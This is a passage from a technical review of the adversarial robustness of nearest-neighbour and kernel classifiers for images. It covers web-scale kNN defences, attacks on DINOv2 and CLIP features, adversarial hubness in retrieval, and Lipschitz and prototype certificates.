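The best version lowered accuracy on unaltered images by eight percentage points and recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the attacks. It performed about as well as the best earlier defences in the same comparison. Combining predictions over several crops of the image gave 45.6% in the grey-box test, and image quilting, which also uses nearest neighbours but for small image patches, gave 61.8% in the black-box test.

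Accuracy rose by a roughly constant number of percentage points each time the collection doubled, at every attack strength tested. Using images with relevant hashtags gave accuracy 1 to 4 points higher than using the same number of random images. This helps explain how a billion chosen images could beat 50 billion random ones, although the features in the larger collection were also more heavily compressed.

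These gains are mostly gains in accuracy on unaltered images. Dividing grey-box accuracy by accuracy on unaltered images gives the share that remains under attack, which is 61% for the ImageNet training set, 50% for the Flickr photographs, 68% for the billion images and 63% for the 50 billion. The comparison is rough because the collections differ in content as well as size, but larger collections did not consistently keep a larger share of their accuracy.

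### Searching with features that the attacker can move

The argument for the defence is about the manifold of natural images in pixel space, but the search takes place in feature space, where the attacker controls the input's position. Suppose an attack moves a picture of a dog to a part of feature space where nearly all natural images show cats. A search of a small collection returns some cats, and a search of a billion images returns 50 cats that match the altered features even more closely. More images help only if the altered picture is still closer to dogs than to anything else in feature space.

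A dense collection also makes the list of neighbours less stable. Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, point out that when two stored images are almost equally far from the input, a tiny change can reverse their order. Such near-ties are common in a collection of a billion images. Their argument is informal and mainly concerns noise. For a classifier, a swap matters only if it changes the predicted label.

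Dubey and colleagues found that features from earlier layers lost less accuracy as the attack grew stronger but gave lower accuracy overall, because they also respond to differences unrelated to an image's content. Their chosen layer comes before the last few layers of the network, and the attacks in the table targeted only the final class scores, so the change in the features may not have reached full size at the layer used for the search. DkNN had the same advantage in 2018 against attacks that were not designed for it.

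They also note that many of the remaining errors confuse similar classes, such as calling a golden retriever a labrador, and that such errors wouldn't help someone trying to pass off an objectionable image as harmless. This is a fair criticism of counting every wrong label as a successful attack, but it applies to tests of all defences.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Dubey and colleagues designed two attacks on their own defence. Both first find the image's 50 nearest neighbours in the attacker's collection and keep that list fixed. One attack changes the image to raise the network's loss on the image and its neighbours together. The other changes it to move its features away from those of its neighbours, so that the search returns different photographs. The defence failed when the attacker had the defender's own billion images.

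They then gave the defender 500 million images and the attacker only part of the data. Accuracy fell as the attacker's collection grew. When both sides had 500 million images, accuracy fell quickly as the overlap between the two collections increased, but the defence still worked when there was little overlap. They conclude that the defence could be practical wherever attackers can't obtain the same hundreds of millions of images, but accept that this secrecy gives no security against a fully informed attacker.

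This conclusion is probably too optimistic, because the attacks were weak and ran for only ten steps. In the printed formulas, the part that deals with the neighbours takes gradients with respect to the neighbours' pixels, which the attacker can't change. Only the first attack has a term that uses the gradient with respect to the input's own pixels, and that term is the ordinary attack on the network. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments followed the formulas, the attacks were much weaker than they needed to be.

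An attacker may not need access to the collection. Sabour and colleagues had already shown how to alter a photograph so that its late features are close to those of a single guide image. If the match is good, a search of any collection will return the guide's neighbours. Averaging and compressing the features discards some of the remaining differences, so it can only make the match closer. It is an open question how well this works at the layer the defence searches, since earlier layers are harder to match.

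Sitawarin and Wagner wrote in 2020 that their attack had a clear advantage over the ones used on ImageNet, because it updates its guides and threshold as the image changes. They therefore thought it was hard to know whether the defence truly improves robustness. They did not conclude that the defence would fail on ImageNet, because they had tested it only on MNIST. Their version of the defence also differed from the original in that it combined features from three layers instead of one, reduced them to 64 numbers, weighted the neighbours equally, and searched MNIST's training images instead of a billion photographs.

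### Frozen features from pretrained models

Few organisations can search a billion photographs, but kNN on the frozen (unchanged) features of a large pretrained network is now a routine test. The official DINOv2 code includes such a classifier, which *SINDER* (2024) uses on ImageNet.

CLIP, a network trained on images and text, uses a close relative of the same rule. Its image encoder $\phi$ and text encoder $\psi$ produce features in a shared space. To classify an image without any training examples, one writes a phrase $t_c$ such as "A photo of a dog" for each class and picks

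$$\arg\max_{c}\ \cos\left(\phi(x),\psi(t_c)\right),$$

as *Robust CLIP* (2024) sets out. This is a nearest-neighbour classifier with a single stored example per class, and that example is a piece of text. It has no vote to hide the gradient. Each similarity serves as a smooth class score, so standard gradient attacks work without a substitute.

A literature search found no white-box test from 2024 to 2026 that compares kNN with a linear classifier on the same frozen DINOv2 or CLIP features. Robustness studies of these models tend to use other tasks. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) trains a linear layer for each task, and *Dithering Defense* (2026) tests DINOv2 on classification, segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval.

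The closest evidence comes from Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. Their attack ignores whatever classifier or search uses the features, and simply makes an image's features as unlike the original ones as possible:

$$\min_\delta\ \cos\left(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\ f(x)-\mu\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average feature vector over some training images. Subtracting it matters because some networks give all images similar features, which makes the raw cosine uninformative. The attack takes 50 gradient steps with a cap of 8 out of 255 on each pixel value. They report results for images whose root-mean-square change is about 2.5 levels, roughly a third of the typical change in the tests of Dubey and colleagues.

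The table includes a retrieval task, which ranks stored photographs of Oxford buildings by similarity to a query. The score is mean average precision, which reaches 100 if every photograph of the right building ranks above all the others.

| Model | Task | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | Classification, PascalVOC (accuracy) | 96.3 | 0.1 to 7.9 |
| DINOv2, small | Retrieval, easy queries (precision) | 82.1 | 0.6 |
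| DINOv2, largest | Retrieval, easy queries (precision) | 85.2 | 7.4 |
| CLIP | Classification by text, ImageNetV2 (accuracy) | 55.95 | 0.03 |

The results in the first row vary with which of the network's outputs the attack targets. An attack on the classifier itself reduced its accuracy to zero, as did the attack in *Robustness Tokens* (2025). The same small model kept 95.8% accuracy after JPEG compression and 94.5% after blurring, so accuracy on damaged images is a poor guide to accuracy under attack. CLIP's 0.03% is below the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes, because the attack moves the image away from its true class.

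The retrieval results matter most for kNN, since retrieval is a neighbour search. A precision near zero means that the right photographs are no longer near the top of the list, so a vote among the top few would include hardly any correct neighbours. A kNN classifier might do somewhat better, because recognising a broad class is easier than recognising one building. The attack does not use the stored photographs, so keeping the collection secret, as Dubey and colleagues suggest, would have made no difference here, though the Oxford collection is tiny compared with theirs and the network is different.

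The attack's success depended heavily on how well the attacker knew the network. Pulfer and colleagues made adversarial images using the public DINOv2 model and tested them on versions trained further. On Imagenette, accuracy on these images was 0.2% for the original model, 10.4% after light retraining that adds a few weights, and 92.4% after retraining all the weights. Attackers who had the retrained weights could presumably attack the retrained models directly.

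Some studies report much higher accuracy under attack. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy trained linear classifiers on frozen ResNet-50 features and measured 32% to 41% accuracy on ImageNet (*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, 2025). These figures are averages over several attacks, including some that apply the same change to every image. An attacker would use whichever attack works best, so the averages overstate robustness.

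There is little reason to expect kNN to do much better than a linear classifier on the same features. Both receive the same vector, so an attack that moves it deep into another class's cluster defeats both. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compared both kinds of classifier on features trained to resist attacks, using CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. A vote among 50 neighbours performed similarly to the network's own classifier, but the comparison is fair only if the attacks on the two were equally strong. For the same reason, a test of kNN on DINOv2 or CLIP features would need to attack either the features themselves or a smooth substitute for the vote.

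### One stored image for thousands of queries

The attacks described so far all change the image to be classified. In many retrieval systems, such as those on shopping sites and social networks, users can also add images to the collection. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) shows that one added image can appear in the results of thousands of unrelated searches. The attack uses hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be unusually close to many others.

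The attacker takes any image $g$, such as an advertisement, and collects about 100 typical queries. With each query's features scaled to length one, let $c$ be their average. The attack then solves

$$\max_\delta\ \cos\left(\phi(g+\delta),\,c\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le 16/255$$

by projected gradient descent with 1,000 steps. It needs the encoder but not the other stored images.

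The test used 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, with 25,000 captions as queries. With ImageBind, a model that encodes images, text and sound in one space, a single altered image was the top result for 85.1% of the captions. Among unaltered photographs, the largest hub was the top result for only 102 captions. The share of searches with a correct photograph in first place fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. The share with a correct photograph in the first ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because the altered image takes up just one place.

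The attack works well because image features and text features form separate clusters. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between a photograph and its own caption is only 0.311. An altered image aimed at the centre of the captions had an average similarity of 0.392 to them, so it was closer to the captions, on average, than their own photographs were.

The attack was much weaker when the query was an image, which is closer to kNN. On a set of bird photographs, with one stored image for each of 200 species, the altered image ranked first for 5.5% of queries with ImageBind and 4.1% with one version of CLIP, but it ranked in the top ten for 87.7% and 90.7%. If a kNN classifier used these features, one such image would rarely decide the label at k = 1, and at k = 10 it would supply one of the ten votes for most queries. An attacker would need to add several to control the result. Zhang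 and colleagues note that adding more than one is easy, but they tested only one at a time.

Web-scale defences may share this weakness, since Dubey and colleagues filled their collection with public images from social media. An attacker could upload images that the network misclassifies and that lie close to many others. To be retrieved as neighbours, these images would have to compete with a billion genuine photographs rather than 200 or 5,000, and nobody seems to have tested whether the attack would still work.

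Query-bank normalisation partly protects retrieval systems by lowering the score of any stored image that ranks highly for too many typical queries. On MS COCO, it reduced the share of queries for which the general attack ranked first from 85.1% to zero. Attackers can get around it by targeting one topic. Images aimed at a cluster of related captions ranked first for all the captions in that cluster without normalisation, and for 95.3% of them with it. Normalisation also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to recompute its scores whenever someone adds an image.

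The attack's success varied widely when the attacker had no access to the encoder. Adversarial images made using other models ranked first for about 77% of captions on ImageBind and 76% on one version of CLIP, but for 0.2% or less on another version of CLIP and on AudioCLIP, a model that also handles sound.

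## Training and certifying features for nearest-neighbour classification

Attacks on frozen features work because a small change in pixels can move the features a long way. Some researchers have tried to limit this movement by training the network differently, and others by proving a bound on it.

### From a margin in features to a margin in pixels

Suppose an input's features are at distance 3 from the nearest stored example of its own class and at distance 5 from the nearest example of any other class. If the features move by less than 1, the first distance stays below 4 and the second stays above 4, so a classifier with k = 1 still gives the input the same label. This guarantee applies to changes in the features, but the attacker's limit is on changes to the pixels.

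To connect the two, let $f$ be the function that computes the features, and suppose it stretches distances by at most a factor of $L$, called its Lipschitz constant:

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

A change of size $\epsilon$ in the pixels then moves the features by at most $L\epsilon$. By the same triangle-inequality argument as for raw inputs, the label is safe while this movement is less than half the gap between $d^+$, the distance to the nearest own-class example, and $d^-$, the distance to the nearest other-class example:

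$$2L\epsilon<d^--d^+ .$$

With distances of 3 and 5, $L=1$ certifies every input change smaller than 1, but $L=20$ certifies only those smaller than 0.05. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) gives the same rule for any classifier. If the classifier keeps its label for every feature change up to $r$, the whole system keeps its label for every input change up to $r/L$.

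Shrinking the features does not increase the certified change. Dividing them all by 20 lowers $L$ from 20 to 1, but it also lowers the two distances to 0.15 and 0.25, so the certified change is still 0.05. Training improves the certificate only if it widens the gap between the two distances relative to $L$.

*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (Touza, 2026) gives a simple condition of this type for k neighbours. If $d_{(k)}$ and $d_{(k+1)}$ are the distances to the k-th and next nearest examples, the set of neighbours stays the same while $2L\epsilon<d_{(k+1)}-d_{(k)}$. This is stricter than necessary, because most neighbour swaps leave the majority unchanged. For odd k, the same triangle argument gives a less strict condition. Let $m=(k+1)/2$. The own class keeps its majority while $2L\epsilon$ is less than the distance to the $m$-th nearest example from all other classes together, minus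 the distance to the $m$-th nearest own-class example.

For example, suppose k = 3 and $L=1$, with own-class examples at distances 3, 3.5 and 6 and other-class examples at 5 and 5.2. The third and fourth nearest examples overall are at 5 and 5.2, so Touza's condition certifies changes below 0.1. The second-nearest own-class and other-class examples are at 3.5 and 5.2, and comparing these distances instead certifies changes below 0.85.

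Even the better condition can be far too conservative. The triangle inequality allows for an attacker who moves the input's features directly away from one example and directly towards the other, which is possible only if the features lie on the line between the two examples. If the examples are at distances 3 and 5 from the features and 4 apart, the boundary between them is 2 away, but the inequality guarantees only 1.

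Using $L$ also makes the certificate looser, because $L$ covers the most sensitive direction at the most sensitive input, while a certificate for one image needs only a bound that holds within the attacker's budget around that image. Khan and colleagues note that computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. A common substitute is the product of the layers' largest stretch factors, so four layers that each stretch changes by up to a factor of 3 get a bound of 81, even if no single change is stretched by the full factor of 3 in every layer.

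### Voting on adversarially trained features

Adversarial training penalises a network when small changes in the pixels raise its loss, so it should also make the features more stable. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner trained a network this way, froze it, and classified each input by a vote among its 75 nearest neighbours in the feature space of one layer. The training objective contains no term for the neighbour vote. The table compares the vote with the network's own output, using the mean ℓ2 distance that the attacks needed to succeed.

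| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, vote | Distance, network | Distance, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.78% | 98.70% | 1.47 | 2.11 |
| MNIST | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 94.70% | 97.26% | 2.91 | 3.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.99% | 93.01% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 80.45% | 79.45% | 1.24 | 2.30 |

The attack on the vote was adaptive but crude. It minimised the sum of squared distances between the altered image's features and those of about 100 examples from another class. That sum equals a constant plus about 100 times the squared distance to the examples' average, so the attack only pulled the features towards that average. Sitawarin and Wagner's better attack of 2020 reversed the result on MNIST. They did not repeat the CIFAR-10 test, where the vote's lead was much larger, so that lead may also be partly due to the weak attack.

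The gradients were more clearly misleading for a version trained against ℓ∞ changes. The gradient attack had difficulty finding adversarial images for it, which made it look very robust, but an attack that uses only the predicted labels found adversarial changes averaging about 2.0 in size on the first 100 test images.

Sitawarin and Wagner also measured how much each MNIST network stretches a very small input change in the network's most sensitive direction, averaged over a thousand test images. Two of the networks, an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, learned without labels. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, and a variational autoencoder also adds randomness to the compressed version.

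| Features | Local stretch | Mean distance, vote |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 1 | 3.14 |
| Autoencoder | 1.47 | 3.07 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 1.76 | 3.04 |
| Variational autoencoder | 2.12 | 2.09 |
| Ordinary training | 26.24 | 2.11 |

Adversarial training cut the stretch, which is how much a network magnifies small changes to its input, from 26 to less than 2. However, the nearest-neighbour vote was as easy to fool on the variational autoencoder's features as on the ordinary network's, even though the ordinary network stretched changes twelve times as much. A low stretch does not certify robustness, because the measure applies only to tiny changes and does not account for the gap between the classes.

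### Training on distances between examples

Another approach puts the distances between examples into the training loss. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, imagine picking a random neighbour for each example in a batch, with closer examples more likely. The loss measures how improbable it is that the neighbour has the same label:

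$$\ell_{sn}=-\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}} .$$

Here $b$ is the batch size, $x_i$ can be an image or its features, and the temperature $T$ sets how much distant examples count. With one same-class example at distance 1 and one other-class example at distance 2, the chance of picking the right class is 95% at $T=1$ and 51% at $T=100$.

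A low loss means that examples of the same class lie close together and far from other classes, which suits classification by neighbour vote. Frosst and colleagues nevertheless maximise the loss in the hidden layers while training the last layer to classify as usual. They expect that mixing the classes in the hidden layers will group images by features that several classes share. An unusual input should then land away from the training data, with few neighbours from its predicted class, rather than inside one class's cluster.

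This raised average accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on MNIST, 0.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, DkNN's credibility also followed its accuracy more closely as the attacks grew stronger. The attacks were FGSM and BIM with access to the network, plus adversarial images made on other networks. None targeted the neighbour search, so the tests do not show how reliable credibility would be against an adaptive attacker. Frosst and colleagues say they do not claim robustness to adversarial inputs.

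Sitawarin and Wagner tried both signs of the loss on MNIST and reported the best setting, which minimised it. The tighter clusters gave the nearest-neighbour vote its highest accuracy, 99.40%, but compared with ordinary training, the mean distance to a wrong label fell from 2.11 to 1.71 and the local stretch rose from 26 to 38. Tighter clustering evidently made the features more sensitive to changes in the input, and the wider separation between classes did not offset this.

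Wang and colleagues, who built the ASK attack, also use their loss for training. Their defence trains on two adversarial copies of each image:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L_{\mathrm{ce}}(x+\delta_1,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta_2\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L_{\mathrm{ask}}(x+\delta_2,y)\right].$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training on the network's class scores, and the second does the same for the neighbours at a chosen layer. Searching the whole training set at every step would be too slow, so the method draws comparison examples from a smaller batch. The table gives the accuracy of a five-neighbour vote under the ASK attack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Both extra losses were applied to the fourth convolutional block.

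| Dataset | Blocks searched | Adversarial training | With soft nearest neighbour loss | With ASK loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 35.1% | 38.3% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 36.7% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 and 4 | 41.0% | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| Imagenette | 3 | 34.4% | 32.1% | 37.9% |
| Imagenette | 4 | 26.7% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| Imagenette | 3 and 4 | 34.5% | 34.1% | 35.8% |

At block 4, the older loss accounts for most of the improvement, and the ASK loss adds only 0.3 percentage points on Imagenette. The ASK loss has a clearer advantage at block 3. It also makes the network's own output more robust, raising accuracy under a standard gradient attack from 31.7% to 40.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.6% to 29.9% on Imagenette.

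These attacks were adaptive, since they followed the gradient of a substitute for the vote through the defended network. Running the attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the ASK defence's accuracy at block 4 only from 43.6% to 42.9%. But the defence was trained against the same loss that the attack used, and it might do worse against a different one. The sigmoid attack and *AdvKnn* used different objectives, but they test this poorly because both were already much weaker than the ASK attack on the network with adversarial training alone. The defence kept at least 53% accuracy against them on CIFAR-10.

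The baseline was also easy to beat because it was trained with perturbation budgets of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on Imagenette, while the test used 8/255 on both. When Wang and colleagues added their loss to TRADES instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose by 0.7 percentage points at block 3, 6.3 at block 4 and 7.0 for the two together.

### Networks with a known limit on stretching

None of these training methods provides a value of $L$, so none gives a certificate. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore also built an autoencoder whose encoder has $L=1$ by design. It is trained to reconstruct images and to separate those with different labels at its narrowest layer, up to a threshold distance. An image gets the label of its single nearest neighbour at that layer. The certified ℓ2 change is half the difference between the distance to that neighbour and the distance to the nearest example with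 a different label.

| Compared in | Accuracy | Mean certified change | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.8% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First layer | 97.0% | 0.86 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Second layer | 97.2% | 0.78 | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third layer | 97.5% | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Narrowest layer | 97.5% | 0.39 | 26.7% | 0.0% |

On MNIST, using the learned features instead of raw pixels raised accuracy by less than one percentage point and reduced the certified distance by more than half. A network with $L=1$ cannot increase distances, and this one shrank them at each layer. The certified distance is at most half the feature distance to the nearest other-class example, so it cannot exceed half the pixel distance to that example. Features can do better than raw pixels only if they shrink an image's distance to its own class more than its distance to the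 others.

The certified figures are low partly because the triangle inequality gives a loose lower bound. For k = 1 on raw MNIST pixels, the certificate averages 0.96 here, while the exact mean was 1.49 in the earlier sample of 100 images. For the first layer, the certified mean is 0.86 and a heuristic attack succeeded with a mean change of 1.82, so the true mean minimum lies between those two values.

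For comparison, Sitawarin and Wagner cite results for two other classifiers. A network trained to have a large margin relative to its Lipschitz constant had a mean certified change of 1.02 at about 95% accuracy, and ABS, which models each digit class separately, had one of 0.69 at 99% accuracy. These results date from 2018 and 2019, so they do not show how the method would rank against today's certified networks.

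### Learning the distance itself

A simpler alternative to a deep network is to learn how much each input feature should count. A Mahalanobis distance does this with a matrix $M$:

$$d_M(x,z)^2=(x-z)^{\top}M\,(x-z).$$

If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary Euclidean distance. Any other valid $M$ amounts to a linear transformation of the input followed by Euclidean distance, so the boundary between two examples $a$ and $b$ stays flat in input space. The smallest Euclidean change that takes $x$ to the boundary is then

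$$\frac{d_M(x,b)^2-d_M(x,a)^2}{2\,\|M(b-a)\|}.$$

This needs no estimate of $L$, and multiplying $M$ by a constant leaves it unchanged, but other changes to $M$ can affect it greatly. Suppose an input and its nearest own-class example are both at $(0,0)$, and an other-class example is at $(4,\,0.4)$. If the classifier uses the Euclidean distance, the boundary is 2.01 away. If $M$ multiplies the second squared difference by 100, the boundary is only 0.40 away in Euclidean distance, although the input is farther from the other-class example in the new distance.

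*Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) chooses $M$ to maximise the smallest adversarial change for each training example. On six datasets, this lowered both certified error and error under attack compared with existing ways of learning $M$. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) also enlarges the margin of a learned distance, but leaves non-linear distances, which would include those from deep networks, to future work. The restriction to linear distances is serious for photographs, because no linear reweighting of pixels can replace a convolutional network.

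Touza lets the matrix vary with the input, so that a feature can matter in one region and not in another. The distance from an input to a stored example uses the matrix at the input, so an attacker who moves the input also changes the distance function. The stretching factor becomes

$$\kappa=\sqrt{\Lambda}+\frac{H\varrho}{\sqrt{c}},$$

where $\sqrt\Lambda$ is the most that any permitted matrix can stretch a change, $H$ limits how fast the matrix changes from place to place, and $\varrho$ is the radius of a ball that contains the data. The constant $c$ keeps the matrix from ignoring any direction completely. The label for k = 1 is safe while $2\kappa\epsilon$ is less than the gap between the two distances.

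This bound is valid but nearly useless at the settings in Touza's experiments. At those settings, the second term is about $4{,}820\,\varrho^2/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a typical squared distance between a training example and the nearest of a few reference points. The examples and reference points all lie inside the ball, so $\tau$ is at most $4\varrho^2$ and $\kappa$ is at least 1,200 on every dataset. With distances of 3 and 5, the bound certifies only changes below about 0.0008. The actual distances may change far more slowly than the bound allows, since it covers every matrix the method could have learned.

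Touza tested robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the inputs and found that one set of weights for the whole space was more robust to noise than local weights. This test gives little evidence about robustness to attacks. No method differed significantly from the rest in ordinary accuracy over 13 datasets.

### Comparing inputs with prototypes

A nearest-prototype classifier replaces the stored training set with a few learned examples per class, called prototypes, and returns the label of the closest one. The certificate is half the gap between the distances to the nearest wrong-class and right-class prototypes. The classifier already computes those distances, so certification takes almost no extra computation. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann published this certificate in 2020. Khan and colleagues report that they could certify a whole test set in about the time randomised smoothing takes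 for one CIFAR-10 image. Randomised smoothing is slower because it classifies many noisy copies of each image.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) replaced the triangle inequality with exact calculations and tighter lower bounds. Khan and colleagues report that this raised certified accuracy on MNIST by about six percentage points over the 2020 method at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. It was the best result at the time among methods whose certificates do not depend on random sampling.

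On CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein certified 40.5% of test images, with 80.3% accuracy on unaltered ones. An adversarially trained network scored 71.6% on unaltered images and 9.8% under attack. This comparison limits the attacker's changes by LPIPS distance rather than pixel distance. LPIPS, which is designed to match human judgements of similarity, measures the distance between the features that a fixed network computes for two images. Measuring the attacker's change and the classifier's margin in the same feature space removes the need for $L$, but the certificate then doesn't cover changes that are small in pixels and large in LPIPS, which are the reason ordinary features are easy to attack.

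For pixel budgets, Khan and colleagues train the network to stretch less. For each training image $x_i$, they add Gaussian noise to get a copy $x_i'$ and penalise the network if the features move too far:

$$\sum_i\max\left\{0,\ \|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|^2-L^2\|x_i-x_i'\|^2\right\}.$$

The network is then frozen, and one prototype is fitted per class. On MNIST, this system kept 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of every network trained without the penalty collapsed. As with CLIP, the attack can use the gradients of the distances directly. None of the six models in the comparison was adversarially trained, so the result does not show whether the penalty, which takes less compute, can replace adversarial training.

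Khan and colleagues call this robustness empirical, since random noise cannot prove a limit on $L$. Random noise is also a weak test in a high-dimensional space. For example, a function of 784 pixels might stretch one direction by a factor of 20 and leave the other 783 unchanged. Typical random noise has only a small component in the sensitive direction, so the function stretches the noise as a whole by a factor of about 1.2, whereas an attacker would perturb the input in the sensitive direction alone and get the full factor of 20.

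### Do the kernel-machine results apply to kNN?

Kernel machines compare an input with every training example and add up weighted similarities:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

Here $K$ is the kernel, a measure of similarity that falls with distance, and $\alpha_i$ contains a fitted weight for each class. A Gaussian kernel is $e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, where the length scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls. For two examples at distances 3 and 5, the kernel value of the nearer one is about 3,000 times as large if $\sigma=1$, but only 1.4 times as large if $\sigma=5$. With a short length scale, a kernel machine therefore behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier.

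*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* concludes that kernel machines are more robust than networks without adversarial training, and sometimes about as robust as adversarially trained ones. Most of the evidence comes from Fashion-MNIST and two other sets of small greyscale images, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (more digits in the style of MNIST). The comparisons used fully connected networks and LeNet, a small convolutional network, and one further comparison used a larger modern network.

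The attacks were reasonably strong. The study used projected gradient descent and an adaptive-step version from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. It also used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, to check for gradient masking. This check revealed masking only in approximate kernel machines that replace the Laplacian kernel (whose similarity falls exponentially with distance) with random features. However, all these attacks used the same loss, and according to the study, attacks tuned for neural networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are.

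The largest advantage over adversarial training is at budgets far larger than those used in training. On KMNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy, while an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%. The LeNet was trained with budgets of about 8/255, about a fifth of the test budget. On unaltered images, however, kernel logistic regression was less accurate than nearly all the other models.

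The kernel alone does not explain the result either. With the same Gaussian kernel on the same test, a support vector machine kept 16.2% and ridge regression 12.5%, both below the adversarially trained LeNet. These methods differ from kernel logistic regression in how they fit the weights and set the length scale, and a plain neighbour vote has no equivalent of either step.

Another comparison used 388 Fashion-MNIST images that every model classified correctly, and estimated the smallest ℓ∞ change to each that would cause a misclassification. The median estimate was larger for kernel logistic regression than for the adversarially trained networks. These estimates are upper bounds on the true minimum, and the attack may give tighter bounds for networks than for kernel machines.

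The study also tested recursive feature machines, which learn a matrix $M$ and apply the kernel to the transformed inputs. Training starts with a standard kernel machine, finds the directions in which its output changes fastest, gives those directions more weight, and repeats. On SVHN, this raised accuracy by 20 percentage points and produced the most robust model tested. On KMNIST and QMNIST, the version without learned features was more robust, and further rounds of learning reduced robustness. This is the same trade-off as in the certificate, because the matrix stretches the directions that help separate the classes, and an attacker can use those directions too.

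On CIFAR-10, kernel machines had a small advantage over fully connected networks, beating them on four of five randomly chosen pairs of classes by up to four percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under the ℓ2 norm and more robust under ℓ∞.

The kernel-machine study did not test kNN, but two of its findings are relevant. A shorter length scale, which makes a kernel machine more like a nearest-neighbour classifier, increased robustness. The results on simple greyscale images also agree with earlier results for a one-nearest-neighbour classifier on pixels, which held up well against kinds of changes that a network's adversarial training had not covered. Both findings concern distances between raw inputs or linear transformations of them. They provide no evidence about how much a deep network amplifies a change in the input, which affects the robustness of a kNN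 vote on that network's features.
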